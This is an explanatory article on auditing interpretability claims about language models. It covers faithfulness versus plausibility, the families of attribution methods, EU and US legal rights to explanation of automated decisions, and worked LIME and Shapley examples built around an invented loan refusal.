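# Auditing interpretability claims about large AI models

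## What is an interpretability claim, and which methods produce one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies why AI models behave as they do. It mostly studies neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training, and especially large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An interpretability claim is a statement about how or why a model produces its behaviour, offered as true of that model. Researchers make such claims when they publish findings about how models work, developers when they describe what they have found inside them, and companies that deploy a model when they give customers reasons for its decisions.

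Such a claim can be wrong, and the people who receive it usually have no way to tell. An auditor of an interpretability claim checks whether the evidence supports it, using criteria set beforehand. What the auditor can examine depends on what the claim is about and which kind of method produced it. Understanding why requires a rough picture of what a language model computes.

### From text to output

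A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the model, which only returns probabilities, from the system that contains it, which picks the tokens and may add tools or other models.

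The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text: for a given token it computes how relevant other tokens are, turns those scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other tokens accordingly. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of a layer as an addition:

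vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each attention and MLP part only adds to the existing vector, so the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything these parts added. This makes it easier to work out what a single part contributed. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model predicts its training text better, but nobody writes down what a given number should stand for. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn and not what they learn.

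A language model has no parts labelled by a programmer. A bank's ordinary software might have a variable called "missed payments", which anyone who opened the code could find. In a language model, information about missed payments would be a learned representation, which is an unlabelled numerical pattern acquired in training and spread over many activations. Looking at single neurons (individual numbers in a layer) helps little, because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

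A correlation is also not enough to show that a pattern in a model's activations represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions for this, illustrated here for missed payments. First, one can tell from the activations whether the applicant missed payments. Second, removing that information makes the model worse at its task. Third, copying the pattern from an application with missed payments into a run on a clean application makes the model more likely to mistake the clean application for one with missed payments. The third condition is needed because a pattern that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it.

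Anyone with a model's weights can exactly compute every activation and repeat any experiment, which is far more than a biologist can do with a cell. But these computations don't provide an account of the model at a level a person can use. Interpretability claims are attempts to provide one.

### What a claim asserts, and how it can be convincing and false

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. One application shows a short credit history (H), missed payments (M) and a postcode (P). The model rejects it, and the bank sends the applicant a notice that gives "short credit history" as the main reason.

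That notice contains an interpretability claim. Its explanation target, the thing to be explained, is a single output, the refusal. Other claims explain a pattern of behaviour (the model refuses people from certain postcodes more often) or an internal computation (how the model combines H with M). An explanation is local if it covers one output and global if it covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. The bank could be right that H decided this application but wrong to tell a regulator that its model lends mainly on credit history.

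Suppose two banks using different models receive the same application. Both models reject it, and both banks send the same notice giving a short credit history as the reason. At the first bank, a longer credit history would have led to approval with everything else unchanged. At the second, a longer history would have made no difference, but a different postcode would have got the applicant the loan. The notice is accurate only for the first model, yet it is equally convincing in both cases because people expect lenders to care about a short credit history.

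Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is accurate. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model does or computes, so checking it requires examining the model as well as the explanation. Researchers sometimes conflate the two. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) is a small comparison of three methods that score the words of a sentence by their effect on a sentiment classifier. It defines faithfulness as the extent to which the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction. One method does well in the comparison partly because it picks out words like "wonderful" and "engaging". A human reader would pick the same words, but that doesn't establish whether the classifier relied on them.

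"Does or computes" in the definition of faithfulness covers two standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it yields the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter and requires that, over a stated range of inputs, the intermediate values the explanation predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual activations there. A one-line rule, "refuse if the history is short", could reproduce every decision of the first bank's model and still misdescribe how the model arrives at them. That rule may well be good enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do with an application unlike any it has seen. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, how precise an explanation should be, and by what measure, depends partly on what somebody wants to do with it.

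*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) distinguishes an interpretability method, which extracts insights from a model, from an explanation, which also communicates them in understandable terms to the people concerned. Computing a table of scores is a method, and it becomes an explanation when someone chooses which scores to show and tells the reader what they mean. The second bank's notice could have gone wrong at either step. The method may have wrongly given H the highest score, or it may have correctly put P on top and the person who wrote the notice preferred a reason that sounded better. These faults need different remedies, and an auditor who sees only the notice cannot tell which one occurred.

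### Three families of methods

The methods behind interpretability claims differ in what they observe, and on that basis most of them fall into three families.

| Family | What it observes | Access it needs | Question it answers | Conclusion most often overdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs, outputs, and the model's own words about its outputs | The ability to run the model on chosen inputs; for some methods, its gradients | Which parts of the input does the output depend on, and what reasons does the model give? | That the model reached its output by the route the explanation describes |
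| Example-based | Training examples, or reference cases similar to the input | The training data or a set of reference cases; usually the weights, or the means to retrain | Which examples shaped this output, or which known cases resemble it? | That the model used the feature a human notices in those examples |
| Mechanistic | Activations, weights and internal components | White-box access, that is, the weights and activations themselves | Which internal states and steps produce the output? | That the part somebody found is the whole mechanism, or that information present inside the model is information it uses |

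In the loan case, a behavioural method might lengthen the credit history and run the model again, or ask the model for its reasons, which gives a self-explanation. Training-data attribution, the main example-based method for large models, would estimate which past applications in the training data made the model more likely to refuse the loan. A mechanistic method would look for the activations that encode the postcode and alter them to see whether the decision changes. Deliberately changing an input or an internal state in this way is called an intervention.

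Audits tend to be most useful on the points in the last column of the table. Behavioural results hold for the inputs that were tested. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can agree on all of those inputs while one relies on a sound feature and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. They also observe that training-data attribution explains behaviour entirely by the data and leaves out the computation in between. If the refusal traces back to a batch of old refusals, and those applicants had short histories and also lived in the same district, the attribution does not show which of the two the model picked up. Mechanistic findings are often incomplete because a pathway that affects the output may be one of several.

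Access also determines who can make which claims. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that methods that need the weights do not work on models that outsiders can reach only through a text interface, and that the training data of a large language model is often unknown or inaccessible. In such cases, outsiders can use only behavioural methods.

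### Cases on the border

Some methods do not fit neatly into one row. Chain-of-thought text, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is behavioural evidence because it is output that a person can read without seeing the model's activations. But the text also helps produce the answer, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi class it as a system-level explanation, which concerns the loop of model and software and does not explain why the network gives one token a higher probability than another. Singh and colleagues expect reasoning written before the answer to be more faithful in general than reasons supplied afterwards, but add that its fidelity varies. In the loan example, the model might write several sentences about credit history that do push it towards refusal, while the postcode in the application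 also pushes it that way but goes unmentioned. The text is better behavioural evidence if somebody edits it and finds that the answer follows the edit.

Gradient-based attribution is a form of feature attribution, although it requires access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how much the output would change for a very small change in some other number, and one computes it by working backwards through the weights. The method uses gradients to score each part of the input, which addresses the behavioural question of which inputs matter. Barez and colleagues treat input attribution as non-mechanistic for this reason, but note that the same technique can score internal components, where it begins to overlap with mechanistic work. Its classification therefore depends on what it is used to explain.

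Labelled internal features are the hardest case. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a very large set, in the hope that people can interpret each one. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. The feature is internal, but the evidence for its label is a set of examples and someone's interpretation of them. If a feature in the bank's model fires on passages about poor neighbourhoods, the label "poor neighbourhood" is a hypothesis about a correlation, and the feature may have no effect on the model's loan decisions. The definition used by Barez and colleagues requires a feature's activation to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Under that definition, a labelled feature supports a mechanistic claim only after someone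 has increased or decreased its activation and seen the relevant behaviour change. Without that test, the label is closer to an example-based explanation of part of the model.

### Other ways to divide the field

Published taxonomies divide the field differently. The closest to the three families comes from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They distinguish feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution, which assign scores to parts of the input, training examples and parts of the network, respectively. Their scheme doesn't include a model's own account of itself. They argue that the three branches developed in separate research communities and differ mainly in perspective, because all of them rely on the same few techniques: changing something and watching the output, computing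 gradients, or fitting a simple linear model to the results. All three branches also use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, which can be input features, training examples or neurons.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, methods that share a technique also share its weaknesses. They report that attribution results vary with the random seed in all three branches, so an auditor who distrusts a single run of a feature-attribution method should be just as wary of a single run on neurons. They also acknowledge that their grouping by technique leaves out some methods, including sparse autoencoders, and that some researchers think the branches are better kept separate. Even if the methods share mathematics, auditors have a practical reason to keep the branches separate, because they differ in the computation and access they require. Shapley scores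 for the words of an application require many runs of the finished model. Exact Shapley scores for training examples require retraining the model on many different subsets of the data, and scores for neurons require white-box access.

Another common scheme sorts explanations into two categories that mix scope with source of evidence, although the two vary independently. Singh and colleagues separate local explanation of a single output from global or mechanistic explanation of the whole model, and they count the influence of training data as global. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, likewise contrast local explainability with mechanistic interpretability. But an explanation can be both local and mechanistic. One line of circuit research (a circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular computation) traces how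 internal features produce a model's decision on one particular input. Data attribution, in the form that Zhang and colleagues define, is also local, because it scores training examples for one test output. An auditor who doesn't separate scope from source of evidence will have no category for some of the claims that matter most to an individual applicant.

Calderon and Reichart avoid this by describing each method by several properties, including its scope, the access it needs and the mechanism it explains. The mechanism can run from input to output, from a human concept to the output, from input to internal state, or from one internal state to another. They class chain-of-thought as a natural-language explanation that runs from input to output. To see who uses which methods, they selected about 2,000 relevant papers from more than 14,000 and had a language model classify them, with over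 90% agreement with human experts. Nearly half of the papers from outside the language-processing field used natural-language explanations, and explanations of internal components were rare. The study dates from 2024 and counts research papers, so it is only a rough guide to what banks and hospitals use. It suggests that people outside the field mostly encounter behavioural explanations, including the kind most easily mistaken for faithful because they sound plausible.

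### The dispute over "mechanistic"

The name of the mechanistic family is disputed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it to Chris Olah, who coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the gradient-based pictures of important pixels that dominated interpretability in computer vision and were increasingly doubted. The approach was new in computer vision, but when its followers moved to language models, they entered a field where others had been studying the internals of networks since about 2016 and had run a popular workshop since 2018. The older community complained, often in public, that the newcomers, who mostly published on blogs and forums, were rediscovering known results.

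Saphra and Wiegreffe find that the word "mechanistic" has four meanings in use as a result. In the narrow technical sense, it covers research that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate representations. In the broad technical sense, it covers any research that examines activations or weights. It is also used as a cultural label, either for work from the community around Olah's programme or for interpretability research as a whole. Usage has not always been consistent. One popular 2022 guide counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique. Gradient-based attribution, which the word was coined to exclude, has since returned as a mechanistic tool.

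It is also unclear whether the term has become standard. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar history of the clash and concludes that academia has not broadly adopted the word. A year earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe had reported that the older community was already adopting it, encouraged by grants and student interest. Barez and colleagues describe once scattered communities converging under it. Their survey is the most recent of the three, and its long list of contributors from both traditions lends some support to that description.

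How much a mechanistic claim has to show matters more for audits. Barez and colleagues require the analysis to engage with the model's internals and to make causal claims that rest on interventions. Training-data attribution meets neither criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard: a mechanistic explanation must be about the model rather than the surrounding system, refer to real entities inside it, give a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, and be falsifiable. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines falsifiable as yielding testable predictions. A continuous chain is hard to provide, even for induction heads, which are among the best-known findings in the field. These are attention heads that, given "ABABA", look for an earlier "A" and help the model predict the "B" that came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this result falls short of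 an end-to-end standard because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how, after attending to the earlier "B", it comes to predict "B" as the next token.

Suppose a bank's supplier reports that a "mechanistic analysis" shows the bank's model refuses loans because of short credit histories. If the supplier is using "mechanistic" in the broad technical sense, it may only have found activations that correlate with short credit histories. The criteria of Barez and colleagues require that somebody changed those activations and saw decisions change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires an unbroken account from the words of the application to the refusal. An auditor would have to ask the supplier which of these it has.

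## What do laws and users need an explanation to do?

How much evidence a bank's supplier needs depends on who will use its explanation. An engineer who has to repair the model may need a circuit, but a rejected applicant has no use for one. Similarly, the European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that the right a person wants to exercise often determines what a company has to disclose. For example, someone with a right to correct errors needs to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors went into the decision.

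### Users and the errors that defeat their purposes

| User | What they do with the explanation | Error that defeats the purpose | Flaw they can often accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Decides whether to contest a decision, and on what grounds | It names a factor that made no difference, or omits one that did | A simplified account of the computation |
| Developer | Finds and repairs a fault | It predicts the outputs correctly but puts the cause in the wrong place | Technical language that few people can follow |
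| Supervisor | Checks many decisions against a rule | It omits a forbidden factor, or holds only for the cases in the sample | Imprecision about the weight of lawful factors |
| Safety evaluator | Predicts what the model will do in new situations | It fits the tested inputs and fails on others | Gaps that have no bearing on dangerous behaviour |

In the loan example, the second bank rejected the applicant because of her postcode, but its notice gave a short credit history as the reason. If she believes the notice, she may wait two years, apply again and be rejected again. She also has no reason to challenge the use of her postcode, which may be her best ground for a complaint.

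Suppose the bank then learns that the postcode decided the application, and its developers delete that field from the form. If the model can also infer the district from the name of the applicant's employer, the refusals will continue. The explanation was true of the original application, but to stop them the developers needed to know how the model represents the district and every way that information affects the decision.

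A supervisor often has to establish that something does not happen, such as a bank refusing people because of where they live. A thousand accurate refusal notices would not show this if each gave only the main reasons. The supervisor also needs to know the explanation's coverage, the share of the relevant decisions or computation that it accounts for.

Safety evaluators test models for dangerous behaviour, but they often cannot stage the situations that worry them most. They might want to know whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when nothing suggests it is being tested. An explanation that only summarises the test results does not answer this. Most legal rules on explanation concern people affected by a model, who need less from an explanation than evaluators do.

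### The Austrian phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, after the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least where a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK this information.

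The firm went to court and claimed trade secrecy. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the firm had calculated the score, but the firm disclosed nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a second court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. That court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

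In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The controller (the organisation responsible for processing the data) must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The Court derived this from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they cannot do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. Complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining. If the actual profiling gave a different result from the one the firm had sent CK, the firm had to explain how it reached the actual result.

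The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful. A notice giving sensible reasons that played no part in the decision would not meet this requirement. But the Court also held that a controller cannot satisfy the duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. Under the judgment, the formula alone would not have been enough. By the same reasoning, a bank that published all the weights of its language model would still have to give applicants an explanation.

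The Court of Justice of the EU suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could instead find it enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Behavioural methods can test such a statement on a language model. Only the first bank could truthfully say that a longer credit history would have changed the result. But the company chooses which changes to report. If a clean payment record would also have reversed the second bank's refusal, the bank could accurately report that and leave out the postcode.

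It is unclear how far the duty goes for a language model. The expert's list shows that the Austrian courts were dealing with a calculation that had separate factors and a value for each. A language model has learned representations instead of such a list, and nobody wrote down its "procedure and principles". If an accurate account of how the result depends on the data is enough, banks can comply by using behavioural methods. If a court wanted the steps inside the network, probably no bank could supply them. The judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the controller used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the duty to explain the procedure supports the same reading.

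Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

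### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person may use it when a deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, makes a decision based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person sends the request to the deployer, not the company that built the system.

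The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that the list includes credit scoring, life and health insurance, and eligibility for public benefits. The decision need not be fully automated. If a loan officer reads the model's recommendation and then makes a real decision of her own, the guaranteed GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 still can. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

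The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. For a loan refusal, the bank would explain whether the system refused the loan by itself, produced a score that the bank compared with a cut-off, or advised an officer who was free to disagree. A bank can describe this without any interpretability method, but it has to describe what happens in practice. If its officers always follow the recommendation, calling the model "advisory" would mislead the applicant.

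The other is "the main elements of the decision taken", and what that requires is much less clear. Hospes and colleagues note that the article contains no detailed instructions for companies. When they wrote in February 2025, there was no case law on it, though a Bulgarian case had reached the Court of Justice.

On a narrow reading, the main elements are parts of the bank's decision, not of the model's computation. The bank would write that the model rated the application as high risk, that the rating fell below the cut-off and that an officer confirmed the refusal. This would explain how the bank used the output but not why the model produced it. The wording of Article 86 gives this reading some support because, unlike the GDPR, it does not mention the "logic involved".

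BEUC reads Article 86 much more broadly. It wants the explanation to cover the specific data used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome. It also wants people to learn enough to recognise breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data, because they cannot use their right to complain under the Act without that information. BEUC relies on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment and says that Article 86 uses the same wording as the GDPR provision in that case, but the two share little beyond the word "meaningful". The argument from purpose is stronger, because the Court interpreted the GDPR right by asking what it is for, and the same method would favour a fuller explanation under Article 86. However, no explanation of a single refusal could show whether the training data were biased, and a bank that bought its model may not know. BEUC asks for official guidelines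 and warns that without them the right could become a formality.

Going by the Act's wording, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Everything outside the listed exceptions applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission page places Article 86 in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions.

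But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 covers no systems before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that list already exists. Neither article resolves this. The question matters most where a person took part in the decision, because the GDPR already covers fully automated refusals.

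### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the specific, principal reasons. The federal consumer finance regulator, CFPB (2022), confirmed in a statement that this duty also applies when lenders use complex algorithms, and called for "specific and accurate" explanations. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the accompanying circular, lenders must give the precise reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

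The regulator went further in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of reasons, and the circular stated that lenders may not rely on it if its reasons do not accurately identify why they refused. JD Supra quotes the circular's warning to lenders who "simply select the closest factors". The second bank's notice could have come about this way, if an employee ticked "short credit history" because the form had no box for a postcode.

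The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents. The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation that impose the duty to give reasons, but lenders and enforcers no longer have an official statement of how that duty applies to models that nobody can fully explain.

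To identify the "principal" reasons, a lender must rank the factors by how much they mattered, and the quality of that ranking can be measured. The notice does not have to describe the computation. A list of reasons also doesn't tell the applicant how much would have to change. For example, "missed payments" may mean that one fewer would have been enough, or that she had no chance. The WBK Firm's *CFPB Addresses Adverse Action Notices Resulting from AI Credit Models* notes that the same statute prohibits discrimination on the basis of protected characteristics, and a wrong reason can hide a breach of that prohibition. If the second bank's model uses the postcode as a stand-in for race, its notice hides the fact that the applicant most needs to know.

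### Bank supervision and generative AI

US bank supervisors want to understand lending models because a bad one can cost a bank money. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), covers testing, monitoring and validation, including whether a model is conceptually sound and how its results turn out. It also covers models that a bank buys from others.

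The bulletin says that generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are "novel and rapidly evolving" and "not within the scope of this guidance". It therefore covers a statistical credit-scoring model but apparently not a language model that writes out its lending decisions. Its definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

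The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The OCC states that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says that generative tools remain subject to general expectations for risk management and governance. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. For now, an American bank that lends with a language model has no specific supervisory guidance on what it should be able to explain about the model.

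### Truth, clarity and who can check

Of these laws, only the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, expressly requires both a true account of what the controller did and a form that the person can understand. The American rules require a notice to identify the main reasons truthfully, but not to explain the mechanism. Article 86 expressly requires only that explanations be clear and meaningful. It has no equivalent of "actually applied", though one can argue that a false account of the system's role explains nothing. An auditor who tests only whether applicants understand their notices would therefore miss much of what the GDPR and the American rules require.

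None of these rules guarantees that the recipient can verify what she is told. The Austrian court had asked about this because it feared that companies could supply false information and make the right worthless. Its expert had proposed that CK receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice of the EU did not adopt that requirement. It confirmed that people can check whether the data held about them are correct, but left it to authorities and courts to examine material containing secrets or other people's data on a person's behalf. An applicant who has only the notice may never discover that its reasons are false. CK's case was unusual because the good score she received clearly contradicted the refusal.

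## What can inputs, outputs and the model's own account show?

Anyone who can run a model on inputs they choose can check some of the claims in a refusal notice by changing an item in the application and seeing whether the decision changes. Feature attribution uses such experiments to give each item a score, and a counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different decision. A self-explanation, in which the model writes out its reasons, is easy to produce because it needs no experiment, but someone still has to check it.

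Suppose a third bank receives the same application, with its short credit history (H), missed payments (M) and postcode (P). Its model gives each application a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses any that scores 0.5 or more. An auditor runs the model on eight versions of the application. In each version, the auditor either keeps the applicant's value for an item or replaces it with a reference value: a long history, no missed payments, or a postcode in an average district.

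| Items left as stated | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | Approve |
| H | 0.6 | Refuse |
| M | 0.3 | Approve |
| P | 0.2 | Approve |
| H and M | 0.9 | Refuse |
| H and P | 0.6 | Refuse |
| M and P | 0.8 | Refuse |
| H, M and P | 0.9 | Refuse |

If each item could take only these two values, the table would fully describe how the output depends on the items. Real applications have many more items and values, so an explanation has to summarise, and the methods differ in what they leave out.

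### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) summarises such results with a simpler model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases this method on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one input.

The method first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It creates variants by removing parts at random, runs the model on each variant and records the output. It then fits a surrogate, a simple model that adds up one number for each part that is present. The best surrogate is the one with the smallest error:

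error = sum over all variants of (weight of the variant) × (model's score − surrogate's score)²

LIME gives more weight to variants that resemble the original input. It also limits how many parts the surrogate may use, so that a person can read the result.

For the loan, if all eight versions count equally, the best surrogate is:

score ≈ 0.15 + 0.375 for H + 0.325 for M + 0.125 for P

This makes the short history the main reason for the refusal. But suppose the auditor counts only the original application and the three versions that differ from it in one item. The best surrogate is then:

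score ≈ 0.5 + 0.1 for H + 0.3 for M + 0 for P

Now missed payments are the main reason and the postcode no longer appears. The two results come from opposite extremes of a LIME setting that controls how quickly a variant's weight falls with its distance from the original. An American lender, which has to state its principal reasons, could therefore change the reason at the top of its notice without changing the model.

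The surrogate with equal weights also fits badly in places. It gives 0.6 for M and P together, where the model gives 0.8. A sum of separate contributions cannot express that the postcode matters only in combination with missed payments. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits. The choice of parts can also hide a cause. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", and the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain that label. A long application has too many variants to run them all, so LIME takes a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling adds uncertainty to the explanation.

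LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After the students saw the image patches LIME picked out, only three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. LIME's explanations were right about the flaw, so the experiment didn't test whether students would notice a wrong explanation.

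### Shapley values for the refused loan

How much an item adds to the score depends on which other items are already there. A short history adds 0.4 on its own, 0.6 if the applicant has also missed payments, and only 0.1 if she has missed payments and lives in this postcode. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging an item's contribution over every order in which one could add the items. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods together on this basis under the name SHAP. The formula for item i is:

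Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S without i of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of items, s is the number of items in S, and f(S) is the score when the items in S stay as stated. With three items, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one item, and 1/3 when S contains both other items.

| Item | Added to nothing (1/3) | Added to one other item (1/6 each) | Added to both others (1/3) | Shapley value |
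|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.4 | 0.6 (to M), 0.4 (to P) | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.3 (to H), 0.6 (to P) | 0.3 | 0.283 |
| P | 0 | 0 (to H), 0.5 (to M) | 0 | 0.083 |

The values add up to 0.7, the difference between this applicant's score of 0.9 and the reference score of 0.2. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent item gets zero, and that an item's value does not fall if the model changes so that the item contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three requirements, provided the explanation is a sum of contributions. The equally weighted LIME surrogate lacks local accuracy, since its numbers add up to 0.975 for an application that scored 0.9. With one set of weights, the same kind of fit gives exactly the Shapley values.

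Even with this proof, the Shapley values describe the model only partly. If the auditor replaces only the postcode, this applicant's score stays at 0.9, but the model does use postcodes. Adding P to M alone raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, so an applicant with a long history and some missed payments would get a loan in an average district and be refused one in this district. The postcode's Shapley value of 0.083 shows that the postcode affects the score but not how, because the value would be the same if the model added 0.083 for this postcode to every application. A supervisor looking for discrimination would need the individual rows of the first table.

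The values also depend on the reference. If the auditor had chosen a reference postcode that the model treats just like the applicant's, every contribution of P would have been zero. Standard SHAP averages over possible values of the missing items instead of fixing a single reference, but the usual shortcut treats the items as independent, so it can run the model on combinations of values that hardly occur in reality. The number of runs also doubles with each added item, from eight for three items to more than a million for 20, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample.

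With a language model, it is even less obvious what should replace a missing word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging over every token that could fill the gap, each weighted by the probability the model assigns it there. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the whole prompt and its probability when that token is unknown. This avoids an arbitrary reference value, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which a chatbot's users usually can't see. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on only eight models and seven prompts. They say the scores describe statistical relations between texts, not the model's decision process, and note that earlier research found token scores to be unstable when the text is paraphrased.

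### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about scores than about what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who earns £30,000 and learns that she would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. Such a statement describes how the output would differ if some inputs changed and the rest stayed the same. It makes no claim about the model's internal workings. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation partly because they believed the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet* that there is such a right, but it suggested that a statement very close to theirs might be enough.

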